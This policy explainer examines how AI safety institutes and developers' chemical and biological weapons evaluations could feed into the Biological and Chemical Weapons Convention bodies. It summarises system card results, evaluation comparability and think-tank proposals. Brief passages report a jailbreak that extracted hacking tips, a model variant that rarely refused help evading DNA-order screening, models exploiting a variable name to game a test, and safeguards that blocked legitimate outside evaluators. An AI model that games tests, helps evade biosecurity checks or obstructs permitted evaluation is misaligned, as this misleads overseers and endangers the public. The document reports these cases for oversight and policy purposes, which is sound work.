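# Proposals to connect AI safety institutes and developer evaluations with weapons treaty bodies

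## The treaty bodies, the AI evaluators and the gap between them

Two treaties ban chemical and biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, covers weapons made from living organisms or from toxins, the poisons that organisms produce. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, covers toxic chemicals. Since 2023, a separate group of institutions has formed in response to a newer worry that advanced AI models could help someone make such weapons. Several governments have founded AI safety institutes, which test models for dangerous abilities, and AI developers run their own tests.

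AI evaluators have little formal contact with the treaty bodies, which are the organisations, offices and meetings that serve the two conventions. There is no standing arrangement for sharing AI test results with these bodies. Researchers and some governments have proposed connecting the two groups through briefings, shared findings or joint lists of experts.

### The treaties and their offices

Article I of the BWC commits a country never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. Article II obliges it to destroy any it already has or divert them to peaceful purposes. Article III forbids it to help anyone else acquire them, and Article IV obliges it to prevent their development and production on its own territory. The CWC imposes similar obligations for chemical weapons, including a duty to destroy existing stocks. Both treaties define the banned weapons by their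 purpose rather than by a fixed list of substances, so they already ban weapons designed with an AI model.

The treaties differ in how they check compliance. Members of the CWC must declare certain chemicals and facilities and admit international inspectors. The BWC had 189 States Parties (member countries) in September 2025, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit's *Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production and Stockpiling of Bacteriological* (2025), but it has no verification system. A country that suspects a breach can consult the others or ask the UN Security Council to investigate. The Council's five permanent members all belong to the treaty, and any of them can veto the request.

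The United Kingdom illustrates how information travels under the CWC. British law requires companies, universities and anyone else who works with certain toxic chemicals to report that work to the government and open their sites to inspectors. The responsible office deals with about 350 organisations a year, according to the UK government's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. The national declarations then go to The Hague. This system covers chemicals and the places that handle them, and has no procedure for a developer to report that its model is unexpectedly good at chemistry.

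The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) has roughly 500 staff. Inspectors in its Inspectorate Division carry out on-site verification, according to the OPCW recruitment notice *Inspector (P-3)*. A Scientific Advisory Board of 25 independent specialists advises the Director-General on scientific developments relevant to the treaty, and the Director-General can create temporary groups under the Board to study a single subject. Member states approved a budget of EUR 82.9 million for 2026, including EUR 33.2 million for verification (OPCW, 2025). The same budget decision provides for 210 inspections of industrial sites in 2026 and 241 in 2027.

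The OPCW does not have all of that money. In November, Deutsch (2026) reported for Reuters, in *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis*, that a quarter of the annual budget was missing, largely because the United States had not paid, and that the OPCW might have to pause its work on destroying banned munitions in Syria. A month earlier, Koblentz (2026), in *Chemical Security Is National Security*, had described a US halt to funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons. An organisation in this position will struggle to hire AI specialists, even if its new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, is keen on the subject.

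The BWC has nothing comparable. Its nearest equivalent is the Implementation Support Unit (ISU), a small team inside the Geneva branch of the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, which services meetings, collects national reports and encourages more countries to join. It has no inspectors or scientific board. In 2022 the members increased its staff from three to four. The BWC Meeting of States Parties' *Draft report of the 2025 Meeting of States Parties* (2025) lists five ISU officers and an intern. The budget for the entire Convention was a little over USD 2.1 million a year, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *The Biological Weapons Convention* (2024). The OPCW's approved budget is more than forty times as large at the exchange rate in the Reuters report. Almost two-thirds of the BWC's members pay less than USD 1,000 each.

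Some members want something bigger. In December 2024 the United States proposed a BWC organisation at about half the cost of the OPCW, and Kazakhstan presented the third version of its plan for an International Agency for Biological Security. CBW Events' *End of the first week* (2024), one of the daily reports that Richard Guthrie has written on BWC meetings since 2006, describes both proposals. The American delegation had compared the separate reform topics to the parts of a car. Sweden asked whether the Convention needed a Fiat Uno or a school bus, and preferred the Fiat, the smaller option. Two years later, the Convention has no organisation of either size.

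The BWC has a set of annual forms, called confidence-building measures, which members agreed in 1986 and later expanded. Countries use them to report on research centres, biodefence programmes, disease outbreaks, publication of research, legislation, past weapons programmes and vaccine plants. As of September 2025, the most reports submitted for one year was 113, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit, so more than a third of members did not report even in that year. The forms have no heading for tests of AI models.

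### The BWC Working Group

A permanent channel between AI evaluators and the BWC would most likely have to come out of a negotiation that is now almost over. In 2022 the Ninth Review Conference, one of the roughly five-yearly meetings at which members take stock of the treaty, created the BWC Working Group. All States Parties may take part. The group is to recommend ways of strengthening the Convention under seven headings:

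- international cooperation and assistance in peaceful biology, which Article X promises
- scientific and technological developments relevant to the treaty
- confidence-building and transparency
- compliance and verification
- national implementation, meaning each country's own laws and controls
- assistance to countries that a breach has put in danger (Article VII), with response and preparedness
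- organisation, institutions and money

AI fits most obviously under the second. The Conference also asked the group for recommendations on a body to review science and advise the members. This science advisory mechanism is still under negotiation, but it is the body most likely to receive AI findings regularly on the biological side.

The Working Group had 15 meeting days a year from 2023 to 2026. The Conference urged it to finish before the end of 2025, but it did not. Its tenth and last session runs from 7 to 11 December 2026. The annual Meeting of States Parties follows on 14 to 16 December, and the group's report is due at the Tenth Review Conference in 2027. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) reports that the Chair, the Brazilian ambassador Frederico Duque Estrada Meyer, told delegates in August that the 2027 conference may need to put some decisions into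 effect at once. If the conference only opens another process, implementation could wait for the Eleventh Review Conference in 2032.

The group decides by consensus rather than by vote, so a text passes only if no delegation objects. Meyer describes consensus as a solution nobody likes but everyone can live with. Delegates go through a draft report paragraph by paragraph, highlighting wording in yellow if they have accepted it in informal talks and in green if they have accepted it in a formal session. Even green wording is provisional, because the paragraphs take effect only if the whole report passes. After the August session, 93.5 per cent of the draft was green or yellow, but none of it had taken effect.

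Talks on a legally binding protocol to strengthen the BWC began in the 1990s and stopped in 2001. CBW Events (2025) observed that the negotiating group could have carried on if it had not needed consensus. The consensus requirement can also block much smaller matters. The 2025 Meeting of States Parties was scheduled for three days, with the ISU's annual report on its agenda, but delegates could not agree on a programme of work or rules of procedure and held their final meeting on the first day. A single country could object in the same way to an AI briefing proposed as a formal item at such a meeting.

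### The AI safety institutes

The institutions on the AI side are younger and mostly national, and none is based on a treaty. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute. Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, announced it as the AI Safety Institute at a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, and the government renamed it in February 2025. It has about 100 employees and GBP 360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (The New York Times, 2026). Its main subjects include chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and the manipulation of human behaviour. It has no regulatory power, and it tests models by agreement with their developers, who do not tell it how they trained them.

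Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is part of the Department of Commerce and was called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025. The New York Times put its funding for 2026 at about USD 10 million. The British figure covers more than one year, but it is over 30 times as large even before conversion from pounds to dollars.

The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission and has legal powers. It supervises the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which require developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks. The accompanying code of practice includes chemical and biological risks among them. Japan, South Korea, Singapore and India each set up a body under the older title of AI Safety Institute. China's counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, is an alliance of existing research institutions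 rather than a single government laboratory.

None of the three larger bodies has a mandate to report to a weapons treaty body. The Department of Commerce's June 2025 statement of CAISI's tasks comes closest in subject matter. It directs the center to evaluate AI capabilities that may endanger national security, with biosecurity and chemical weapons among the examples, and to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies. It does not mention the OPCW or the BWC. The British institute's founding paper refers in general terms to sharing information with national and international partners, and the EU AI Office has a broad task of international cooperation on AI. Either could probably brief a treaty body under its present mandate if its political leaders wanted it to, but neither is required to.

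At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, governments agreed to form the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which its members renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025. The ten initial members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. Counting every EU state, they represent 35 countries, fewer than a fifth of the BWC's membership. The list did not include China and India, which have institutes, or Russia and Iran, the two countries that CBW Events singled out for their objections at recent sessions of the BWC Working Group. The treaty bodies deal with all four. The Sussex Harvard Information Bank's *OPCW institutional documents* includes an OPCW press release of October 2026 about work with China on the responsible use of AI in chemical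 safety and security.

*Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (Adan, Guest and Araujo, 2024), written before the network's first meeting, described it as more a gathering of separate entities than an entity in itself. The paper proposed a secretariat and three tiers of membership, including an observer tier for international organisations, companies and academic institutions, among others. Observer status would suit the OPCW well, but the paper discussed other partners, such as the AI summits and the UN's scientific panel on AI.

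### What the tests measure

"Evaluation" covers several kinds of test, and a treaty body that received the results would need to know which kind it was looking at.

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do on specified tasks. Testers might give a model 200 questions from a pastry chefs' examination and compare its mark with those of working chefs. Such tests are common because they are easy to repeat on each new model, but answering examination questions is different from working in a kitchen. Adan and colleagues point to continuing uncertainty about how well results carry over from test settings to the real world.

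In a safeguard evaluation, testers try to get past a model's protections and report how often they succeed or how long it takes. The British institute's team took about six hours to get hacking tips out of a ChatGPT model that was new in the spring of 2026.

An uplift study is an experiment that tests how much an AI model helps people complete a task. In a simple example, 60 volunteers who have never repaired a bicycle each try to fix one with the same broken gear. Thirty may use only a search engine, and the other 30 may also use an AI model. If 12 of the first group and 18 of the second succeed, the success rates are 40 and 60 per cent, and the uplift is 20 percentage points. With groups this small, however, the 95 per cent margin of error is about 25 points in either direction, so the result is compatible with no effect. Narrowing the margin to 10 points would take more than 180 people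 in each group. Uplift studies come closest to answering a treaty body's question of whether AI changes what people can accomplish, but they are slow and expensive.

These tests can give different results for the same model. A model may score well on a knowledge test but refuse to help, or it may help but provide nothing a beginner couldn't find with a search engine. A diplomat who learns only that a model "failed a biosecurity test" cannot tell whether the model scored too high on dangerous knowledge, whether its safeguards failed, or whether people did better with its help.

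### Where a finding stops

If the British institute finds that a new model is worryingly helpful on some biological task, the developer is among the first to learn of it. Xander Davies, who leads one of the institute's testing teams, told The New York Times that companies try to fix the problems and then report back. The institute also works with Britain's security agencies, so a serious finding can reach them too. It may publish some of its results, but it shares much of its research only with certain government agencies and companies.

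An institute might next share its results with other countries' institutes, but Adan and colleagues give two reasons why it might hold back even from these partners. Developers may be less willing to allow testing if they know the results will be shared, which is a serious problem for an institute that depends on their consent. Some results also touch on national security, and governments might not want to give these to every member of the network. Adan and colleagues suggest that methods for the most sensitive tests may be best kept among institutes whose countries already exchange intelligence. If that is the right policy among ten friendly members, institutes are a long way from submitting a paper to 189 governments.

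Within the government that ran the test, the finding would still have to pass from the technology ministry or the security agencies to the foreign ministry, and then to the delegation in Geneva or The Hague. No international rule requires anyone to send it. An official who does pass it on may have to remove so much detail that the diplomat receives only a general warning. Sensitive findings therefore usually stop within one government before reaching its treaty delegation. A country without an institute has no institute findings of its own to pass on.

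Findings that developers publish about their own models can reach delegations more directly, since anyone can read them, but reading them takes work. NTI's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation in Washington, notes that many BWC delegations have few people and little money. At the August session, some delegations had one person available most of the time to cover seven clusters of issues in parallel. A long technical report from a developer, with its own definitions and thresholds, will not be that person's first priority.

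Diplomats therefore mostly learn about AI from public sources. When Meyer opened the August session, he cited recent public reports that researchers had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature. He warned of a gap between such capabilities and the members' collective ability to understand how to govern them. If a government institute had privately reached a more troubling result that month, he would have had no regular way to find out.

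### The links on offer

Briefings are the least demanding of the proposed remedies. An evaluator explains to delegates or treaty staff what recent tests have found and how far to trust the results, without having to share confidential documents. At the OPCW, the secretariat or the Scientific Advisory Board can invite a speaker. At the BWC, a formal agenda item requires consensus, but a government or non-governmental group can host a side event alongside a meeting without consensus. Each briefing depends on someone's goodwill, however. A country can ignore findings it dislikes, and the delegates who attended will have moved to other posts within a few years.

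Sharing findings would mean that institutes or developers regularly send them in writing to a treaty body. How hard this is depends on what they send and who receives it. Adan and colleagues say institutes can exchange evaluation standards, testing software and definitions of AI incidents at very low risk, but may prefer to withhold techniques for drawing stronger performance out of a model. A treaty body might need much less than an institute would want, perhaps a statement that a class of models has passed a certain level, with the kind of test and the degree of confidence. The OPCW already handles confidential declarations from industry under rules in the CWC. The ISU has only a handful of staff, was set up to service meetings, and would need new procedures before a developer trusted it with anything secret.

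A joint expert roster is a standing list of vetted specialists whom both treaty bodies and AI evaluators could consult. A biologist who has designed AI tests could advise a treaty body on what a published score means, and a former weapons inspector could tell an institute which of its test tasks resemble a real obstacle. Many of the people who know the models best work for developers or own shares in them, so independence is hard to ensure. Ian Hogarth, the chair of the British institute, sold his stake in the developer Anthropic when he joined. BWC negotiators have long agreed that experts in the science advisory mechanism should act in their individual capacity. In August, however, they could not settle what should happen to an expert who fails to declare a conflict of interest, or whether the government that nominated the expert would be at fault.

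## What evaluation results show and whether they can be compared across countries

Developers already publish much that a treaty body could read. When a large American developer releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a long document on the model's abilities, safeguards and test results. Outside testers contribute to these cards. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, runs some of the biological tests, and an earlier Anthropic card lists an exercise with CAISI, the American institute. Recent cards give detailed results on biology but very few on chemistry.

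### The latest results

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The company's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates the model "High" for biology and chemistry, the level for models that could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known severe threat. The next level, "Critical", is for models that could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or do the whole job without a human. The four capability evaluations that inform the High rating all concern practical laboratory knowledge, because OpenAI suspects that a lack of it is one of the main obstacles for novices.

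| Test | Questions | Who set the mark | Mark | Astra | Astra, if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 36 virologists | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published lab protocols | 108 | 19 PhD scientists | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on and insider knowledge | 60 | Expert consensus | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished lab protocols | 156 | 12 PhD scientists | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

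In three of the rows, the mark is roughly the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, who did better than four-fifths of the others. For the test of insider knowledge, OpenAI took the experts' most common answer to each question and scored those answers as if one person had given them.

Astra passes three of the four tests, but only two if a refusal counts as a wrong answer. OpenAI prefers the higher count because a model that declines to answer may still know the answer. It also suspects that two of the tests have become so easy that they no longer distinguish new models from old ones, and may drop them.

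OpenAI tested Astra for the Critical level by having it predict the outcomes of laboratory experiments, most of them unpublished. Astra scored below the threshold on all four tests. On the test about the protein shell of a harmless virus, it scored 0.528 against a threshold of 0.600. OpenAI acknowledges that the thresholds for the other three were difficult to set, and it relied partly on a survey of 14 outside experts.

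GPT-6.2 Astra followed on 17 November with the same High rating, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reported. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), its biological scores were mixed compared with earlier models, with no clear jump. More importantly, when SecureBio tested an early variant with OpenAI's separate biological filters switched off, the model rarely refused requests to help evade the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a new variant that refused every such request, as the variants with full protections had all along.

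Anthropic sells one underlying model in two forms, according to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards and is open to everyone. Approved organisations can apply for Mythos, which has looser safeguards. In its September card for Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that the model scored 58 per cent on the virology troubleshooting test that OpenAI also uses. The model scored 0.81 and 0.87 on two long virology planning tasks, where Anthropic treats anything above 0.80 as notable. On a genetic sequence design task, it beat at least three-quarters of the 57 specialists who had attempted the task.

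Anthropic also asked biology experts to rate the model's help. Their median rating was 2 on a scale of 0 to 4, where 2 means it saves an expert meaningful time and 4 means it matches a world-leading specialist. In a separate exercise, five teams, each pairing a biologist with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to use the model to plan a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Graders could not reliably tell which teams had plant-disease specialists and which had generalists.

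Anthropic treats Mythos 5.1 as able to give people with basic technical training significant help with known weapons. It judged that the model does not reach its second threshold, which is the ability to replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop new weapons. In June, Anthropic said the same judgement about Mythos 5 was much less clear than it had been for earlier models.

The November card for Mythos 5.2 describes another team exercise, and *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes its main figures. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would take 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Opus 5.5. Their estimate is weaker evidence than timing a second group that worked without the model. No team's report so far has scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

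Such controlled comparisons remain scarce. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) credited only one of seven developers, Anthropic, with an uplift study, which had 8 to 10 people in each group. The other six included OpenAI and Google DeepMind as well as China's DeepSeek and Zhipu AI. Developers have run more studies since then. OpenAI refers to earlier uplift studies in a real laboratory, and Anthropic listed two uplift trials in its card for Mythos Preview. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB Risk Determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, recommends that Anthropic run larger human trials, develop new tests with third parties, and get independent risk assessments.

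### The working group on evaluation practice

All of these results concern American models. Chinese and European evaluators also run biological tests of AI, but until recently many of them had little technical contact with their counterparts abroad. In August 2026 NTI and Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation based in Beijing, launched a group to increase that contact. According to NTI's *AIxBio Technical Working Group on Evaluation Practice*, the members come from organisations that design or run such tests in China, the European Union, the United Kingdom and the United States, and SecureBio gives technical advice. Membership is by invitation and the member list is private, so outsiders cannot tell whether any AI safety institute takes part.

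The first of the group's four lines of work is comparability. Members will review published tests to determine what two evaluators must keep the same, and what they must at least report, before anyone compares their results. Where the published evidence does not support a comparison, the group intends to say so and describe a study that would support one.

In the second line of work, members will connect test scores to biological risk by matching what each test measures to publicly documented accounts of how someone might cause harm. They will separate cases where AI helps a person with little expertise from cases where it extends what a capable person can already do. A government might respond to these differently, for instance by restricting public access in the first case and watching well-funded programmes in the second.

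The third, validation, is about how good the tests are. A test is of little use if the same model gets a different score each time, if two graders disagree, or if the model was trained on the questions. Members will also examine how capability scores relate to uplift study results and list the abilities that current tests miss.

For the fourth, the group will specify what else a developer needs to know before using each kind of finding to decide on safeguards, access or release. For example, a safeguard result is only useful if the protections in the test match those in the product.

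NTI plans to publish the group's methods, reporting conventions and research priorities for developers, governments and third-party evaluators. It does not mention treaty bodies, although they could use the same documents. The first products should include a research agenda, a classification of biological tests, a common reporting template and an interpretation exercise.

In that exercise, all participants receive the same finding, either hypothetical or already published, and the same stated assumptions. Each then decides what to do about safeguards, deployment and release. If an evaluator in Shanghai would release the model and one in London would not, the organisers try to find out why. The two may read the evidence differently or have different attackers in mind, or their organisations may have different thresholds. BWC delegations could run a similar exercise without technical training,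 and they would probably learn more from it than from a lecture on benchmarks.

The group will not test or certify individual models, audit or endorse a company's safety framework, or decide whether a model should be released. It will not design or coordinate biological experiments. Its reporting conventions will be voluntary.

### Why two results for one model differ

An evaluation score describes how a model performed on a particular test in a particular set-up. The set-up includes the instructions, the tools, the safeguards and how long the model may reason. NTI gives the example of a model with its reasoning effort set to "high" in one test and "max" in another. The scores can differ, and evaluators do not always report the setting.

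Scoring rules also affect results. Astra has three published scores on the virology test. OpenAI reports 55.78 per cent, or 63.11 per cent if refusals count as correct. SecureBio ran the test itself on a pre-release version and got 57.8 per cent, excluding refused questions.

The treatment of refusals does not explain all of the difference. OpenAI's two figures differ by 7.33 points, so Astra refused about 7 per cent of the questions. If OpenAI had left those out, as SecureBio did, its result would have been 55.78 divided by 92.67, or about 60.2 per cent, which is still 2.4 points above SecureBio's figure. The remaining difference may come from the version of the model, the settings or chance.

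Changing the test can even reverse a ranking. Anthropic recently updated its version of the same virology test to suit newer models. On the old version, Opus 5 scored 0.59 and Mythos 5 scored 0.56. On the new one, they scored 0.55 and 0.59 respectively. Anthropic reasonably considers these differences too small to matter, but a delegate who saw only one pair of scores could easily report that one model was more dangerous than the other.

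Developers can also design similar tests very differently. OpenAI and Anthropic both worked with the company Dyno Therapeutics on tests in which a model predicts whether altered virus shells will assemble properly. OpenAI gave its model web access and 5,000 examples with answers. Anthropic gave its model no answers or internet access and, in the main condition, no specialised biology software. The companies also used different statistics to score the predictions.

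Astra fell below OpenAI's mark on OpenAI's version of the test and Mythos 5.1 passed Anthropic's mark on its own version, but this does not show that Mythos is better at the task. Anthropic's mark was the score of a freely available protein model used in a basic way. On OpenAI's version, that same protein model scored 0.288, while Astra scored 0.528, well above it but below OpenAI's mark of 0.600. The virology test has the same problem. Anthropic compares its models with the average expert, at 22.1 per cent, and OpenAI uses the 80th percentile, at about 31 per cent, so a model scoring 25 per cent would exceed Anthropic's comparison score but not OpenAI's.

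Access is a particular difficulty across borders, because outside testers may not always get past a model's safeguards to the model itself. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to a weaker model. An institute abroad with an ordinary account would meet the same obstacle, and might report a low score in good faith while the developer, testing with the safeguards off, reported a high one.

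Comparisons over time are not much more reliable, because developers keep replacing their tests. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) cites several new ones, including a test of whether the model can predict which hypotheses an experiment will support. That test uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics, and there are no published scores on it for earlier models.

### From a high score to a higher risk

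None of the three kinds of test measures biological risk directly, as NTI points out. To estimate risk from a score, an analyst has to specify the attacker, their setting and the steps that lead to harm, and then needs evidence that the model removes an obstacle on that path or makes the harm worse. If the attacker's main obstacle is getting materials or working in a laboratory, a higher score on a knowledge test may indicate little added risk. Evidence that a model can fix failed experiments is more worrying, provided that the attacker could not have fixed them otherwise.

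Comparisons with experts need particular care, because a model that outscores virologists on a test may not be able to replace them. *Biological risk and the AI capability shift* (2026) cites a result from the International AI Safety Report 2026 in which OpenAI's older o3 model outperformed 94 per cent of experts at virology troubleshooting. But on the virology test that OpenAI and Anthropic use, experts averaged only 22.1 per cent, partly because one wrong selection makes the whole answer count as wrong. Experts who do poorly on such a test may still be very good in a laboratory.

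Anthropic found a gap of this kind in Mythos 5.1. Reviewers praised its planning and its reading of the literature, but it also made errors of a factor of ten or more and presented guesses as known values. Users who knew enough to challenge the model tended to catch its mistakes, while others left them in their work. A novice would therefore get less help from the model than its test scores suggest.

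Scores can also make a model seem safer than it is. OpenAI describes its results as a lower bound because better prompting or further training might bring out more capability. A low score may reflect a bad test. OpenAI is retiring a test on protein binding partly because some interim versions of Astra inferred from a variable's name that each question had exactly one right answer.

### One result in the template

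The group's reporting template will have fields for the objective, the system, the procedure, the results, the assumptions, the uncertainty, the limitations and the intended use. An earlier checklist, STREAM, covers the reporting of chemical and biological benchmarks. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared three developers' reports from spring 2025 with STREAM. The group has not yet published its template, but OpenAI gives enough detail on Astra's virology test to try out the fields.

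| Field | Astra's virology result |
|---|---|
| Objective | To measure how well the model solves problems in virology laboratory work |
| System tested | GPT-6 Astra, with its training to refuse some requests |
| Procedure | 322 written questions, some with images; credit only for selecting every true statement and no false one |
| Results | 55.78%, or 63.11% if refusals count as correct; expert average 22.1%, 80th percentile about 31% |
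| Assumptions | Practical know-how is a main obstacle for novices, and written questions are a fair proxy for it |
| Uncertainty | About 5 points either way from the number of questions alone |
| Limitations | No laboratory work and no human users; better prompting might raise the score |
| Intended use | To help decide whether the model needs the safeguards for the High level |

The margin in the table is a standard 95 per cent calculation for 322 questions, and it leaves out every other source of error.

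A diplomat could tell colleagues that Astra answers difficult written virology questions better than most of the specialists who tried them, and that this result, together with others, led OpenAI to apply stronger safeguards as a precaution.

No novice took part in the evaluation, so it does not show that a novice with Astra could produce a virus. OpenAI says that further laboratory studies might change its High rating. Finding out whether the public version would give dangerous help requires a safeguard evaluation. The scores also do not justify ranking Astra below Mythos 5.1, which scored 58 per cent, because the two-point gap is well within the margin of error. Comparing Astra with a Chinese model would require results for both on the same questions, under the same rules and with similar settings.

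### Public information only

Participants in the working group may discuss only lawfully public information, and they must keep any analysis general. NTI bars exact prompts, ways around safeguards, weaknesses of particular models, unpublished test questions and laboratory protocols. It also bars confidential material, even with names removed. Meetings follow the Chatham House Rule, under which people may repeat what they heard but not reveal who said it. The rule protects a participant who criticises an employer's published methods, but it doesn't permit anyone to disclose confidential information.

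The main benefit of excluding confidential material is that the meetings can take place. Evaluators in China and the United States work under export controls and company secrecy, and their governments distrust each other. Without such material, far fewer people have to approve the evaluators' attendance. Whatever the meetings produce will also be safe to share with anyone, including every member of the BWC.

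The drawback is that the group will hear about problems late. SecureBio gave OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October, more than two weeks before the model's release. A SecureBio employee at a group meeting in early November could not have mentioned the variant that rarely refused, even though other evaluators might have wanted to check their own models for the same fault.

The rule also stops members from exchanging unpublished questions, so two laboratories cannot use the group to run the same secret test on both their models. They can agree on an outline, build their own versions separately and publish the results, but this is slower and leaves some doubt about whether the versions match. Because developers choose what to publish, the group's evidence will lean towards results they were comfortable releasing.

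This still looks like a good trade-off for a first arrangement. Diplomats need a common way to interpret results before having more of them would help much, and members can develop one from public examples. However, the group is almost useless for early warning, so a treaty body that wanted to learn of a dangerous model before its release would need a different channel.

### The shortage of chemical tests

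The working group covers only biology, and so do most of the detailed tests in the system cards. *Mind the Chemical Gap*, a newsletter article, argues that evaluators measure biological danger carefully but assume that chemical danger will follow the same pattern. Chemical weapons involve different materials, supply chains and signs of production, so a model could become more helpful with them while its biological scores stayed flat.

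The cards support the first half of the complaint. OpenAI says it prioritizes biological tests and uses them as indicators for the whole biological and chemical category. Its *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), for a life-sciences model, lists eight tests under "Biological and Chemical", and all of them appear from their titles to have biological subjects. It also has a section on medicinal chemistry, but under the model's benefits. Anthropic's automated weapons tests on Mythos 5.1 were all biological too. According to its contents list, Anthropic's card for Mythos Preview gives chemical risk about one page and biological risk about nine.

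It is harder to establish whether biology is a poor stand-in for chemistry. OpenAI's reason for using it is that biological threats could be more severe. That is a fair reason to test biology first, but it does not show that biological scores predict chemical ability. Showing that would require testing a range of models on both subjects to see whether the scores rise together. Neither of the September cards includes such a comparison.

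Little human evidence is available. Anthropic describes ratings from three chemistry experts, two of whom found Mythos 5.1 comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while the third gave it zero. The two higher ratings were above the biology experts' median, which is some reason to worry about relying on biology results, but three people are too few to settle the matter.

The shortcut may do limited harm at OpenAI for now, because a High rating based on biological tests also covers chemistry. It would matter more at the Critical level, where OpenAI's current tests could all miss a model that can help an expert develop a new chemical weapon but is poor at predicting how viruses behave.

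*Mind the Chemical Gap* lists several chemical tests outside the cards, including ChemSafetyBench, with more than 30,000 items, and SOSBench, which covers chemistry among six scientific fields. These measure a model's knowledge, reasoning and refusals. The article is less reliable on the OPCW. According to the article, the OPCW acknowledged the gap in a March 2026 report, but the commentary cited as support dates from November 2025, four months earlier.

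Developers publish few chemical findings for the OPCW to examine, and most of their figures concern biology, where the treaty office is the much smaller ISU. According to the newsletter, no existing chemical benchmark tests whether AI can help an analyst spot a weapons programme in trade records, satellite images and other public data. Inspectors might well find such a test more useful than another chemistry exam, although the article states only low to moderate confidence that it would improve their work.

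## What think tanks and expert dialogues have proposed

Most published proposals on AI and biological weapons call on governments, developers and biosecurity experts to cooperate more closely. Few name an office that should receive information about dangerous AI abilities, and those that do mostly recommend a national agency or a new forum rather than the ISU or the OPCW.

### The INHR recommendations

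The most detailed plan for passing such information between governments appeared in December 2025, from a dialogue that INHR, a US organisation with a Geneva branch, runs with the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), an American think tank. The dialogue deals mainly with the safety of military AI. Its members include retired generals, diplomats and private-sector professionals from 13 countries, among them China, Russia, India and the United States. A separate group on AI and biology began work in May 2024 and met outside experts in Geneva and Shanghai in 2025.

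INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025) makes 20 points about risks where AI and biology overlap ("AIxBio"). Fourteen organisations endorse it, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre, a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, St Petersburg State University, the United Services Institution of India and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. CNAS experts helped with the drafting, but CNAS never endorses such texts as an institution. No government has signed, and a Russian university's support does not bind the Russian delegation in Geneva. Still, very few texts on this subject have Chinese, Russian, Indian, European and American endorsers, and getting them all to agree probably required broad wording.

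Under point 13, each government would create or choose one agency as its official technical contact on AI and biological risk. The agency would connect the national security services, the disease-control authorities and the national AI institute. Without such a contact, an AI tester who finds something worrying may not know whom to call in the health ministry, and the official responsible may never have heard of the institute. INHR's list of offices to connect omits the foreign ministry, which instructs the delegations in Geneva and The Hague.

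Point 19 has almost the same wording, but its agency would be the technical contact for other governments. INHR leaves open whether one agency should do both jobs. A small country would probably want a single office, while a country with large intelligence services might prefer two, so that the staff who talk to other governments never handle the most secret material.

If all 189 BWC members named a contact, there would be 17,766 possible pairs of contacts. Someone would have to keep the list up to date and send out messages meant for everyone, and INHR doesn't assign that task, though the ISU is the obvious candidate. Without a central address, a government could share a finding with only four or five friendly governments and still be following the recommendation.

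Under point 20, governments would set up permanent arrangements for sharing information on AI-related biological threats, in support of counter-terrorism and international peace and security. A report that a particular group is trying to misuse a model is clearly threat information, but a test result showing that a model could help such a group, if one existed, may not be. AI safety institutes mostly produce test results, so a narrow reading of point 20 would leave out most of their work. The reference to counter-terrorism also suggests that police and intelligence services would do much of the sharing, and diplomats might never see the information.

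Only point 17 mentions a treaty. INHR wants governments to strengthen the BWC by "considering the creation of a process or mechanism" to give members expert and scientific support on risks from AI and other new technologies. This was cautious for December 2025, since BWC members had already spent years negotiating a science advisory mechanism. Cassidy Nelson of the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, went further. In *Panelists' Recommendations* (2026), published by the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR), Nelson urged members to adopt the mechanism with AI and the life sciences as its first theme.

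The heading above points 17 to 20 covers chemical as well as biological threats, but INHR mentions neither the CWC nor the OPCW. This is a missed opportunity, because every CWC member must already have a national authority that deals with the OPCW. A government could make that office its contact for AI findings on chemical threats now, without outside approval.

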